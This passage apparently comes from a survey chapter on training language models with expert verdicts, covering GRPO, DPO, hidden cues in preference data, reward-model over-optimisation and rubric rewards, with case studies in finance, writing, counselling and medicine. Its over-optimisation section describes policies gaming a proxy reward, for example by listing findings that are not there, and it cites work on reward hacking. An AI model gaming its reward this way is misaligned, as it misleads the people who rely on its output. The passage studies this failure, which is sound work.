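If reports A, B and C form a group and have rewards of 1.79, 0.41 and 0, the average is 0.73 and the standard deviation is 0.77. The advantages are 1.38, −0.43 and −0.95. Training makes every word of A more probable and every word of B and C less probable, although B's reward is above zero. The algorithm also limits how much one update can change the probabilities and applies the drift penalty as a separate term. For its mathematics training, DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers per question and set β to 0.04.

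Subtracting the group's average suits a reward model fitted to comparisons because it removes the arbitrary shift between tasks. Dividing by the standard deviation is more questionable. Two reports with rewards of 0.50 and 0.52 get advantages of −1 and 1, just as they would with rewards of 0 and 2. A difference that no radiologist would notice then counts as much as a serious error. Every part of a report also gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a false sentence in an otherwise good report along with the rest. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant that scores each step of an answer separately, but it needs a reward model that can evaluate individual steps.

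### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the sampling. The formula for the best policy shows how to get from rewards to probabilities, and they ran it backwards:

*r* = β × ln(new probability / starting probability) + β × ln *Z*

A comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same task. *Z* is the same for both outputs, so it cancels. What remains can go straight into the loss for fitting a reward model:

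loss = −ln σ(β × ln(π(winner)/π₀(winner)) − β × ln(π(loser)/π₀(loser)))

Here π is the probability that the policy gives an output, and π₀ is the starting model's probability of giving it. Minimising this loss trains the policy directly on the comparisons, and any policy implies a set of rewards. In the example, moving from an even split to 80% for A with β = 1 implies a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.5) − ln(0.2/0.5), or 1.39, the same as the radiologists' gap.

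Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes larger corrections where the implied rewards rank a pair wrongly. In tests on summaries, dialogue and the sentiment of film reviews, with models of up to six billion parameters, it matched or outperformed PPO and was much simpler to run. This makes it appealing for a team with a small, fixed set of expert comparisons. But DPO learns only from the outputs in that set. If training leads the policy to write reports unlike any that the experts compared, the standard procedure doesn't score them. A separate reward model can score them, though perhaps poorly.

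### How little a comparison contains

A choice between two outputs has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit of information, and less if the result is predictable. When 80% of radiologists would choose A, one more verdict carries about 0.72 bits on average. A thousand comparisons carry at most a thousand bits, enough to store 125 characters of plain English text. They can still change a model's behaviour usefully, because a pretrained model can already write reports in different ways and the verdicts only have to select among them.

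An expert can give somewhat more information by saying how much better one output is. Five grades of preference allow up to 2.3 bits per comparison. *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments* lists five response categories among the conditions that together allow acceptable reliability in questionnaires that measure several traits at once.

An expert's choice between two outputs teaches the model only about the ways they differ. If two radiology reports both miss a fracture, the model learns nothing about fractures from the radiologist's choice. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure, because the paired answers differ in the relevant way, from those people actually express in their choices.

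People were asked to start conversations about values for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. In PRISM, 21 language models answered independently, and their answers differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers at a time with instructions to reflect diverse values, and these differed more in content. The way developers generate answers therefore limits what they can learn from experts' comparisons. For example, a team that wants to learn how radiologists weigh an uncertain shadow needs pairs of reports that treat the shadow differently.

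Developers also have to look for rare cases deliberately, because collecting comparisons at random is a slow way to find them. If a finding appears in one scan out of 500, then 5,000 comparisons on randomly chosen scans will include about ten that involve it, and the two reports will disagree about it in only some of those.

### Hidden cues

When a radiologist prefers a report that mentions a small nodule and is also longer, her choice doesn't show which difference mattered. A reward model that favors mentioning the nodule would predict her choice, and so would one that favors length. If the two features usually occur together in the data, training can't reliably separate them.

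Movva and colleagues developed a method for finding which cues a dataset contains. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, then subtracts one list from the other for each pair of answers. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe each difference using about four of 32 recurring features, and a language model puts each feature into words. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length stays the same.

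Applying the method to seven well-known datasets revealed both sensible and odd preferences. On LMArena, a website where the public votes between chatbots' answers, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. Refusing the user's request lowered it by 31 points, even though many of these refusals were the right response to a toxic request. Some preferences also conflicted across datasets, with jokes helping an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurting it in others.

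Two findings show how a reward model could learn the wrong lesson from reasonable choices. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of conversations, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points. People presumably wanted help where it was possible, but a model may learn to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether, which would be dangerous in a radiology report. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points, although three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that sustainability was irrelevant to those questions, but a reward model might mark it down even where it is relevant.

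These features account for much, but not all, of what reward models learn. They predicted people's choices with a score of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a full reward model, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They also partly matched the reasons raters gave. Written explanations matched at least one of the features present in the pair 60% of the time, compared with 33% for features that were absent.

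The raters in these datasets were mostly ordinary users and paid annotators, so the results don't show that specialists are as easily swayed by formatting. The researchers also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because their method is unlikely to detect correctness. Experts may well base their choices on correctness above all, and the study provides little evidence about such choices.

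Reward models seem to respond to substance as well as style. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applied a similar technique inside a reward model and found features associated with human preference, including one for ethical considerations and one for structured, analytical content about calculations or programming. But a feature for structured, analytical content would reward a confident calculation whether or not it was correct.

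Developers can correct for a cue once they know about it. Movva and colleagues reversed the verdicts on the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the unwanted preference against refusals was strongest, then trained a reward model on the corrected set. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores hardly changed. When experts make the comparisons, a developer could instead collect pairs matched in length and tone that differ in the finding, or ask for a short critique with each choice. Written criteria also reduce the ambiguity, if the expert can state them.

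### Over-optimisation

A hidden cue may do little harm at first because it often correlates with quality. Ordinary reports that list more findings, for example, may be better. But if the policy learns that every extra finding earns more reward, it will eventually list findings that aren't there. The reward model is a proxy reward, an easily computed stand-in for the expert's judgement. Over-optimisation means training against it so far that the score it gives keeps rising while the expert's rating falls.

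Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which were used to train smaller reward models. The researchers then optimised against the small models while tracking the large model's score. They tried reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-*n*, in which the model writes *n* answers and the small reward model selects the one it scores highest.

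With both methods the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the drift, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-*n*: score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)
reinforcement learning: score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × ln *d*)

The early gain is measured by *a*, and *b* measures how fast it wears off. Under the first formula, the score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), and further optimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it still held when they raised *n* to 60,000.

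Part of the shortfall comes from selecting the answer with the highest reward. If a reward is the true quality plus random error, that answer will tend to be both good and overrated. Gao and colleagues showed that simple random error of this kind would slow the rise in true quality but could never reverse it, so the fall must have another cause, such as errors that grow as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on.

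More comparisons and larger reward models both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, which is discouraging for a team with few experts. But that figure comes from models of the GPT-3 generation and a very wide range of instructions, and may not hold for a narrow professional task today. The drift penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. At any given amount of drift, the large model's score was about the same with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

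DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not eliminate the over-optimisation.

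Until recently, it was unclear how the best achievable result depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain over the starting model, using a simplified model in which answer quality follows a normal curve. The limit grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln *M* and *K*, where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted drift. Allowing more drift therefore stops helping once *K* exceeds roughly ln *M*. More comparisons help only slowly, even when *K* is large enough not to be the constraint. Going from a thousand to a million doubles ln *M*, which by the formula alone raises the limit by only about 41%.

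They tested the formula on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, judged by a 70-billion-parameter model instead of a human. For the smallest reward models, trained without noise in the verdicts, the square root of ln *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the best score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. Plain ln *M* explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the diminishing returns. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the verdicts, the trend remained, with a slightly looser fit. The theory assumes that someone chooses all the pairs in advance, so it leaves open whether developers could do better by choosing each new pair based on earlier verdicts.

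All of these experiments used a model in place of the expert, because real expert grades are expensive. A developer who trains on real verdicts has no such model to check against. The proxy score keeps rising after the peak, so the developer can find the peak only by having experts judge fresh outputs during training.

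## What models have learned from expert verdicts

Developers have also trained models on the judgements of real investors, writers, designers and clinicians. These studies are smaller than the experiments on over-optimisation, and it is often hard to tell how much the experts contributed to the improvement. In one, a language model supplied all the training verdicts and the professionals only checked a sample.

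### Bridgewater's six tasks

The Bridgewater team trained a single model to handle six sorting tasks from its investors' daily work. Three depend on what a document means: whether a news article is relevant to a senior investment professional, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading, and whether a research document helps answer an investor's question. The other three concern boilerplate, the standard text that firms repeat across documents. The model has to find where boilerplate begins in a document or an email. It also has to decide whether a research report contains anything else and, if so, on which page the new material ends.

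These tasks don't all need the same kind of knowledge. Spotting a hint about interest rates in a central banker's careful prose takes experience, but a new assistant could probably find the disclaimer at the bottom of an email. The headline accuracy is an average over all six tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the trained model's lead came from the investors' taste and how much from finding disclaimers.

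### Sending contested labels to investors

Investors' time is expensive, so the team first bought labels from outside vendors whose staff weren't experts. Models trained on these labels did poorly. When the team read the reasoning the models wrote before answering, it noticed that the labels were often wrong.

The team then had investors check only some of the labels. It trained a model on the vendors' labels, ran the model on the same documents and compared its answers with the labels. Wherever the two differed, an investor looked at the document again. If a model can't reproduce a label it was trained on, either the case is hard or the label is wrong, and both are worth an expert's time. The team added the investors' decisions to the training set and tested the final model on separate documents.

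Suppose the vendors' staff usually marked news of a small flotation as uninteresting but mislabeled a few articles. The model would learn the usual pattern, and the labels that didn't match its predictions would go to an investor. If the staff had marked every small flotation as interesting, the model would have learned the same error, and no investor would have seen those articles. The scheme therefore catches careless mistakes but tends to miss consistent ones, which people who lack the investors' knowledge are likely to make. The team doesn't report how many labels investors reviewed or changed.

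### Instructions, labels and engineering

The trained model scored about 35 points higher than the commercial models did with plain instructions. Written instructions from the investors closed roughly 25 points of that gap, so the investors could state most of what was needed when asked. Automatic methods for improving the instructions added no further gain. The remaining gap may reflect knowledge that is hard to put into words, or the commercial models may have applied clear instructions badly. The team doesn't say which instructions Qwen received when it scored 44.8% before training, so the figures don't allow a direct comparison on the same model.

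Qwen clearly learned from the labels, and it seems to have picked up the investors' sense of relevance early on. For the three tasks that depend on meaning, the team also reports an F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most of the relevant documents and picks few irrelevant ones. Basic GRPO raised F1 from 55% to 89%. The final recipe added four more points to F1 and eleven to average accuracy over all six tasks. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the pattern suggests the later engineering mainly helped with boilerplate.

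To see what each part of the recipe contributed, the team removed one part at a time and trained again.

| Training recipe | Accuracy, six tasks | F1, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic GRPO | 73.5% | 89.0% |
| Final recipe | 84.7% | 93.0% |
| Without alternating batches from the six tasks | 72.2% | 89.0% |
| Without the new rule for limiting updates | 74.6% | 90.6% |
| Without the penalty for drifting from a teacher model | 72.4% | 87.9% |
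| With the untrained model as a permanent teacher | 81.6% | 89.4% |

Using the untrained model as the teacher, instead of the best version so far, lowered accuracy by only three points. Removing any of the other three parts lowered it by 10 to 12 points, to about the level basic GRPO had reached. These losses add up to far more than the 11 points that the full recipe gained, so the parts must depend on one another.

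Every version of the final recipe used the same labels, but accuracy ranged from 72% to 85%. The best commercial model reached 78.2% with written instructions alone. So a firm could competently train a model on excellent expert labels and still do worse than by writing good instructions for a commercial model. The trained model does, however, cost about a fourteenth as much to run.

### What counts as a correct answer

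The investors' labels were the only standard of accuracy, and nobody checked whether the articles the model selects lead to better investment decisions. The Thinking Machines post gives no figure for how often investors agree with each other, so it is unclear how far 84.7% is from the best possible score. The team says investors expect at least 80% accuracy from a system they could trust in their daily work, and that the trained model is accurate enough for the firm to use.

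Bridgewater's goal is an artificial investor that can match or exceed human experts across the full range of their work, according to the version of the Thinking Machines post on Bridgewater's site. That post calls document filtering one of the simplest tasks that analysts perform. Success at filtering is weak evidence that the method would work on harder tasks, especially since this kind of training needs a short answer to check against a label, and a memo arguing for an investment has no such label.

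All five authors work for Bridgewater's AIA Labs. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* pointed out that the numbers come from an internal evaluation and that both companies involved have an interest in selling their product. The results could still be right, but outsiders can't check them without the investors' labels.

### A cleaner test of expert corrections

The Bridgewater team gives no score for the models it trained on the vendors' labels, so its results don't show how much the investors' corrections added. A follow-up from August 2026, which shares an author with the June study, makes that comparison for a different task. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL to Achieves State-of-the-Art on Text-to-SQL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn plain-language questions into SQL, the language analysts use to query databases.

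They had experts check about 2,500 examples from a widely used training set, and a second expert verified the corrections. More than half of the supposedly correct queries contained errors. The group then trained Qwen3-235B, the model from the June study, once on the original data and once on the corrected data. The corrected data raised accuracy by 16% on a test set the group had helped to clean, and by 12% and 14% on two it hadn't touched.

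This is good evidence that expert corrections can matter a great deal. But an engineer can show that a database query is wrong and usually explain why, so the experiment supports careful labelling in general, not specifically the idea that labels carry knowledge nobody can state.

Zhu and colleagues also asked o3, an OpenAI model, to look for errors in the examples. About 91% of the errors it reported were real, but it found only a quarter of those that the human experts found. Bridgewater's scheme instead looked for labels that a trained model disagreed with, and may have caught more. Still, the o3 result suggests that a model may not send most of the bad labels to an expert.

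### Professional writers' edits

Prose has no correct answer to check, so training a model to write better requires another source of reward. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish*, used professional editing as that source. They started from a collection of 1,282 paragraphs written by language models and improved by people with training in creative writing, who made about eight edits to each. The editors cut clichés and unnecessary explanations, for example. The researchers paired each edited paragraph with its original and treated the edited version as the better one. The editors had also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing it.

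Chakrabarty and colleagues trained several reward models on 1,000 of these pairs. The best was a small one trained on both the comparisons and the scores. They tested it on five collections of human judgements about which of two texts is better written, and its choices matched the human ones 74% of the time on average. GPT-4o's choices matched 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because it tended to choose text written by AI. In one example, a language model chose its own paragraph over one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux.

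Much of that 74% comes from an easy test. In one of the five collections, the task amounts to telling human writing from AI writing, and the reward model scored almost 100%. A commercial AI detector, which doesn't measure quality, did too. Without that collection, the reward model's average drops to 68%, compared with 56% for the detector. The reward model clearly beat OpenAI's o3, which had no special training, only on the easy collection and on one from the same source as the reward model's training data. When both texts were by humans, the reward model and o3 each scored about 67%.

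On the fifth collection, which contains votes by the general public, the reward model scored 51%, no better than chance. Public votes are noisy, and even the best model tested scored only 60%. But the reward model may also have learned the taste of trained writers, while ordinary readers want something else.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the reward model to choose among edited drafts. They first trained GPT-4o and a Llama model to imitate the editors. For each of 100 first drafts, the trained model wrote 20 edited versions, and the researchers discarded those that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers, recruited through top creative writing programmes, ranked sets containing the first draft, a randomly chosen edit and the edit with the highest reward. Three writers ranked each set.

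The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the first draft. Imitating editors therefore helped only slightly, and most of the improvement came from using the reward model to choose among edits. Overall, the writers preferred the text with the higher reward 66% of the time. Individual writers preferred it more often when the scores were further apart, from 55% of the time when they were within half a point to 80% when they differed by more than three points.

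This study involved no reinforcement learning, because the reward model selected among finished drafts and didn't change the model that wrote them. Selecting from only 20 drafts limits the risk of over-optimisation, since it leaves little room to exploit errors in the reward. The judges came from the same kind of writing programme as the editors, so their agreement shows that the reward captured that community's shared taste. They also compared AI drafts only with one another, and Chakrabarty and colleagues write that the improved text is "no where near expert quality writing".

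### Learning style from finished work

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), another study from the same year, got a more impressive result in fiction and literary non-fiction without using any verdicts for training. Graduates of leading writing programmes and several AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. In blind comparisons, 28 readers with the same training as the graduates chose the AI's passage for quality only about a quarter of the time (estimated from the published odds ratio). The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. The trained readers then chose the AI's passage 58% of the time for quality and 74% of the time for faithfulness to the author's style.

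The judges had a stake in the result because they had also written the human passages, although they never judged their own. If this biased them, it was presumably in favour of humans, which makes their preference for the fine-tuned AI more convincing. The passages were 450 words long, so the result is little evidence of whether a model could sustain a novel.

The two studies don't show whether models learn better from edits or from finished work, because they used different tasks and only the second compared AI with human writers. For style, though, it seems sensible to try imitating finished work first. A model can learn from every choice about rhythm and emphasis in a novel, including those the author may not have been able to explain, whereas an editor's verdict on two paragraphs gives it one bit of information. A firm with years of its best reports on file may not need to ask its experts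 to judge anything.

### Why a correction can teach more than a choice

An edit also shows the model an improvement it might never have produced by itself. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) tested edits against ordinary comparisons for web page design. The researchers, who work at Apple, argue that much of what makes an interface good is tacit knowledge. They asked 21 professional designers to respond to model-generated pages in one of four ways: choosing the better of two, writing comments, sketching on a screenshot, or changing the design directly.

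Wu and colleagues turned about 1,500 expert annotations, consisting of comments, sketches and revisions, into pairs in which the improved page is ranked above the original. They trained models on each kind of feedback, and human judges compared the resulting pages. Models trained on sketches or direct revisions did clearly better than those trained on choices between two pages, and the best model beat the larger GPT-5.

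A designer's choice between two badly designed pages leaves out much of what she knows. She may dislike the layout of one and the colours of the other, but her choice records neither complaint. If she moves a button herself, the before and after versions differ only in what she wanted to change, which also avoids many of the hidden cues that mislead reward models. It is less clear that the designers' judgement explains the gain from training on revisions. Each revision contains a piece of finished design work, so the model may have learned from the example as much as from the verdict.

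### Counselling

Counselling sessions are private, so researchers have trouble getting therapists' judgements on real conversations. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, instead took written descriptions of personal problems from existing datasets and had 20 language models reply to them. They built 34,329 training comparisons from the replies, which they describe as aligned with the preferences of professional psychotherapists.

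GPT-4o made those comparisons, though. Experts in social work and psychiatry had helped write seven principles for a good reply, such as empathy, clarity and encouraging the client to reflect. GPT-4o scored each reply on every principle, and replies with clearly higher averages became the preferred ones. Two therapists, hired through a freelancing website, then judged 200 of the pairs. They agreed with each other on 87% of them and with GPT-4o on an average of 88.5%.

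A reward model trained on the comparisons learned to predict which reply GPT-4o preferred, and was right about 98% of the time. The pairs were fairly easy, because Zhang and colleagues left out those with similar scores. The model can't have matched therapists' preferences that closely, since the two therapists agreed with each other only 87% of the time.

The researchers then used the reward model to train a small Llama model. With GPT-4o itself as the judge, the small model's replies beat GPT-4o's 29% of the time before training and 87% of the time afterwards. When the replies had to be similar in length, the trained model won 77% of the time, so longer answers explain part of its success. The two therapists also compared 200 pairs of replies and clearly preferred the trained model's. Their preference is better evidence than GPT-4o's judgments, but they had already checked the training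 comparisons and judged by the same seven principles, and no clients took part.

Zhang and colleagues also saw signs of over-optimisation. When they trained on the fixed set of comparisons, the win rate rose and then fell. Training on fresh replies, scored by the reward model, was more stable.

Far fewer comparisons come from therapists themselves. For *Eeyore* (2025), ten mental health professionals chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. They made 317 judgements, and the developers kept 250 for a final round of DPO. The model plays a client with depression, so the experts were passing on their knowledge of how patients talk rather than how to help them.

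### Clinical notes

In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) involved physicians more directly. They trained a small Llama model to turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a note for the medical record, starting with hospital records and output from Google's Gemini Pro. Physicians then picked out the best and worst of the model's notes and made corrections, and the researchers used this feedback in two rounds of DPO.

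Three physicians rated notes by the trained model, Gemini Pro and human doctors for 40 conversations, without knowing who wrote each one. About 90% of the individual ratings of the trained model's notes were "acceptable" or better. In the assessment and plan section, where the doctor records conclusions and next steps, the model's notes scored 0.1 points higher out of five for readiness to use than the doctors' notes but were slightly less accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that physicians may tolerate small errors in a note that needs less editing.

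Gemini Pro scored highest on all three criteria, even though it had learned nothing from these physicians' verdicts. It is also unclear how much the verdicts contributed to the trained model's success. Two of three physician reviewers noticed fewer invented facts after the first round of DPO, but Wang and colleagues didn't publish blind ratings from before and after. Raters in the blind comparison didn't know who wrote each note, but they may have favoured the standard format that the project's physicians had agreed on. The model and Gemini followed that format, whereas the human notes varied in style.

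### ChatGPT's replies to people in distress

The largest group of professionals worked on replies to people in crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped change how ChatGPT responds to signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, and emotional dependence on the chatbot. Some wrote ideal replies, some analysed or rated the model's replies, and some gave general advice. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, had outside experts review them, and used them to train the model. OpenAI released the update on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

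Psychiatrists and psychologists then compared more than 1,800 replies from the new GPT-5 and older models. They found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer in those about emotional dependence. OpenAI's headline figure is a larger reduction, of 65% to 80%, in replies that fall short of its guides.

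The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o in conversations chosen for their difficulty, while OpenAI's estimate for ordinary use compares it with the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians' figure is more relevant to expert judgement because it doesn't depend on how well OpenAI's guides and automatic graders capture what clinicians think. But it gives only a relative change, so a 39% reduction could leave very few bad replies or a great many, depending on how often GPT-4o gave them.

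The clinicians who graded the replies belong to a network that OpenAI built and that also helped with the training, although OpenAI calls them independent. They sometimes disagreed. OpenAI also used ideal replies, ratings, written guides and other measures together, so we can't tell from its results which of them worked. If most of the gain came from the guides, the clinicians passed on knowledge that someone had already written down.

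### Filtering, tone, style and decisions

The evidence is clearest for filtering. Bridgewater's model matched investors' labels on documents it hadn't seen, and the large rise in F1 suggests that it learned what they consider relevant. However, the conditions were favourable because the answers were short, a computer could check them, and instructions had already conveyed most of the knowledge.

Tone seems easy to transfer, but also easy to describe in an instruction. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) trained a small model for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. Counsellors who use it "roll with resistance", meaning they don't argue when the client pushes back. The version of DPO that worked best for tone produced replies that beat the untrained model's on attunement to the client 61% of the time. When the untrained model was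 simply instructed to roll with resistance, its replies won 81% of the time.

The trained model also became worse at keeping the conversation directed towards change, winning only 40% of comparisons with the untrained model on this skill. A counsellor needs to be warm without giving up on the purpose of the session, which is harder than being warm alone. The instruction caused no clear loss of this kind, as its win rate was 45% with a margin of error that includes 50%. Developers can probably get an understanding tone just by asking for it, as with the maths tutors' friendly openings.

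The best result for style came from finished books, which contain no expert verdicts. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish*, a reward model learned from edits to choose between drafts roughly as trained writers would, but the drafts themselves remained well short of professional work.

There is very little evidence that models learn to diagnose or make decisions from expert verdicts. The clinical notes contain diagnoses and treatment plans, but the physician has usually stated them in the conversation, so the model only has to record them. A more worrying example comes from the counselling study, in which a client writes of increasing paranoia, including fears that relatives will kill them and that strangers have poisoned the water. Zhang and colleagues praise the trained model's reply for its empathy and detailed questions. Neither that reply nor GPT-4o's suggests a medical assessment, and none of the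 seven principles covers whether a reply recognises a serious illness.

OpenAI's work comes closest, since a model has to detect signs of psychosis or suicidal intent before it can respond well to them. But the clinicians judged whether the replies were desirable, and nobody compared the model's assessment of a person's condition with a diagnosis. In related work, OpenAI notes that the signs can be subtle and spread over many messages. A clinician who grades one reply at a time may miss them, and then the model can't learn from her verdict to look for them.

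## Scoring answers against criteria written by experts

When a clinician marks a reply to a distressed person as poor, her verdict doesn't show whether she disliked the tone or noticed that the reply missed a sign of psychosis. A rubric requires her to state her criteria in a weighted list, which a language model, called the judge model, then uses to mark answers. But experts struggle to state their criteria, which is why developers turned to verdicts. In the study by Lin and colleagues, adding stated criteria seemed to make a model worse at imitating most of the experts.

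Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models fitted to comparisons need a great many of them and tend to pick up surface features such as length and formatting. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Rubric System* that a reward model reduces many considerations to one number, so nobody can see why an answer scored well.

Developers also wanted the kind of automatic checking that is possible in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning has worked best. A legal memo has no answer key, but a judge model can check whether it gives the right filing deadline. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes them as a way to extend reinforcement learning to work that no program can check. In one project it covers, which used models of 4 to 235 billion parameters, small criteria written by experts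 replaced the programmed checks.

### From checklist to reward

The judge model decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, yes or no. The usual reward is a weighted sum:

reward = (points for criteria met − points for faults committed) / total points available

Suppose a lawyer writes four criteria for a memo about a late tax filing. The memo should state the deadline (8 points), cite the right provision (5) and advise the client to keep records (2). It loses 5 points if it discusses a provision that doesn't apply. A memo that states the deadline and advises the client to keep records, but discusses the wrong provision instead of citing the right one, gets 8 + 2 − 5, or 5 points out of 15, for a reward of 0.33.

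*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that awards points for avoiding a fault and divides the total by the sum of all the weights. The same memo then gets 10 out of 20, or 0.5. The choice makes little difference to GRPO, because for any one task the two rewards differ only by a fixed shift and scale, which cancel out.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge model the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. They call this implicit aggregation because the judge model determines how much each criterion counts.

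### HealthBench and PRBench

Two large collections of expert rubrics appeared in 2025. Their makers built them to test models, but researchers soon used such rubrics for training too.

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations between an AI model and a patient or clinician. Some came from language models and others from people trying to make a model fail. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 different criteria in all, or roughly ten per conversation. National Law Review's *HealthBench* lists seven themes, including emergency referrals and whether the model asks for missing context.

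HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that OpenAI said at the launch that recent models already outperformed experts at writing answers to these conversations. Answers earn points from a checklist, so a model that covers everything can score higher than a doctor who writes three good sentences.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) covers law and finance. The data company Scale AI recruited 182 professionals for it. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. These professionals wrote 1,100 tasks based on their own work or on questions from clients, with 10 to 30 criteria for each. For every criterion, the expert first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a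 weight between −10 and 10.

A second expert reviewed each task and its rubric. An independent expert then reviewed every criterion and judged 93.9% of them valid. This last step is a good check on the listed criteria but a much weaker check for missing ones, and experts' explanations usually fail by leaving things out.

The instructions for PRBench may also exclude tacit knowledge. They require each criterion to be objective enough for most readers to agree on whether an answer meets it, and to include all the information needed to decide. A senior lawyer who feels that a letter takes the wrong tone with a particular judge would have trouble writing a criterion that meets these requirements.

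Even with such careful wording, experts often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. When two experts graded answers to 101 tasks, their agreement was 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This fits Ryle's view that applying a rule is itself a skill. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, at 0.61, so a good judge model can stand in for an expert at this step.

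### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues, who also work at Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. They didn't have enough expert rubrics for all the questions, so GPT-4o and another OpenAI model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each one, based on a reference answer. Qwen wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini judged them.

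Implicit aggregation worked best. The trained model scored up to a relative 31% higher on HealthBench than a model whose judge had rated each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. However, the scientific model improved by up to 7% on a multiple-choice test, where that wouldn't help. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question because it missed what mattered for that question.

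A smaller experiment used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training, so it could include the physicians' own rubrics.

| Training method | Score on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
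| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed rating against a reference answer, but the gap is 0.3 points. In the last two rows, the model trained on rubrics that a language model had derived from reference answers did just as well as the model trained on physicians' criteria. This result is more interesting, because HealthBench scores answers on physicians' criteria, which should have favoured the second model. An expert may contribute as much by writing a good answer, which she does every day, as by explaining what makes it good. A language model can then derive the criteria from that answer, much as GPT-4o drew tutoring advice from teachers' replies.

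### Vanguard's hundred graded examples

Writing a rubric for each question takes a lot of experts' time. Researchers at the investment firm Vanguard instead tried to train a model with one short rubric and about 100 graded examples. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, worked on query rewriting, in which a model turns a user's question into a better search query. Their October 2026 paper describes four steps:

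1. Experts grade about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2, depending on whether the documents that each one retrieves answer the question, and explain their grades.
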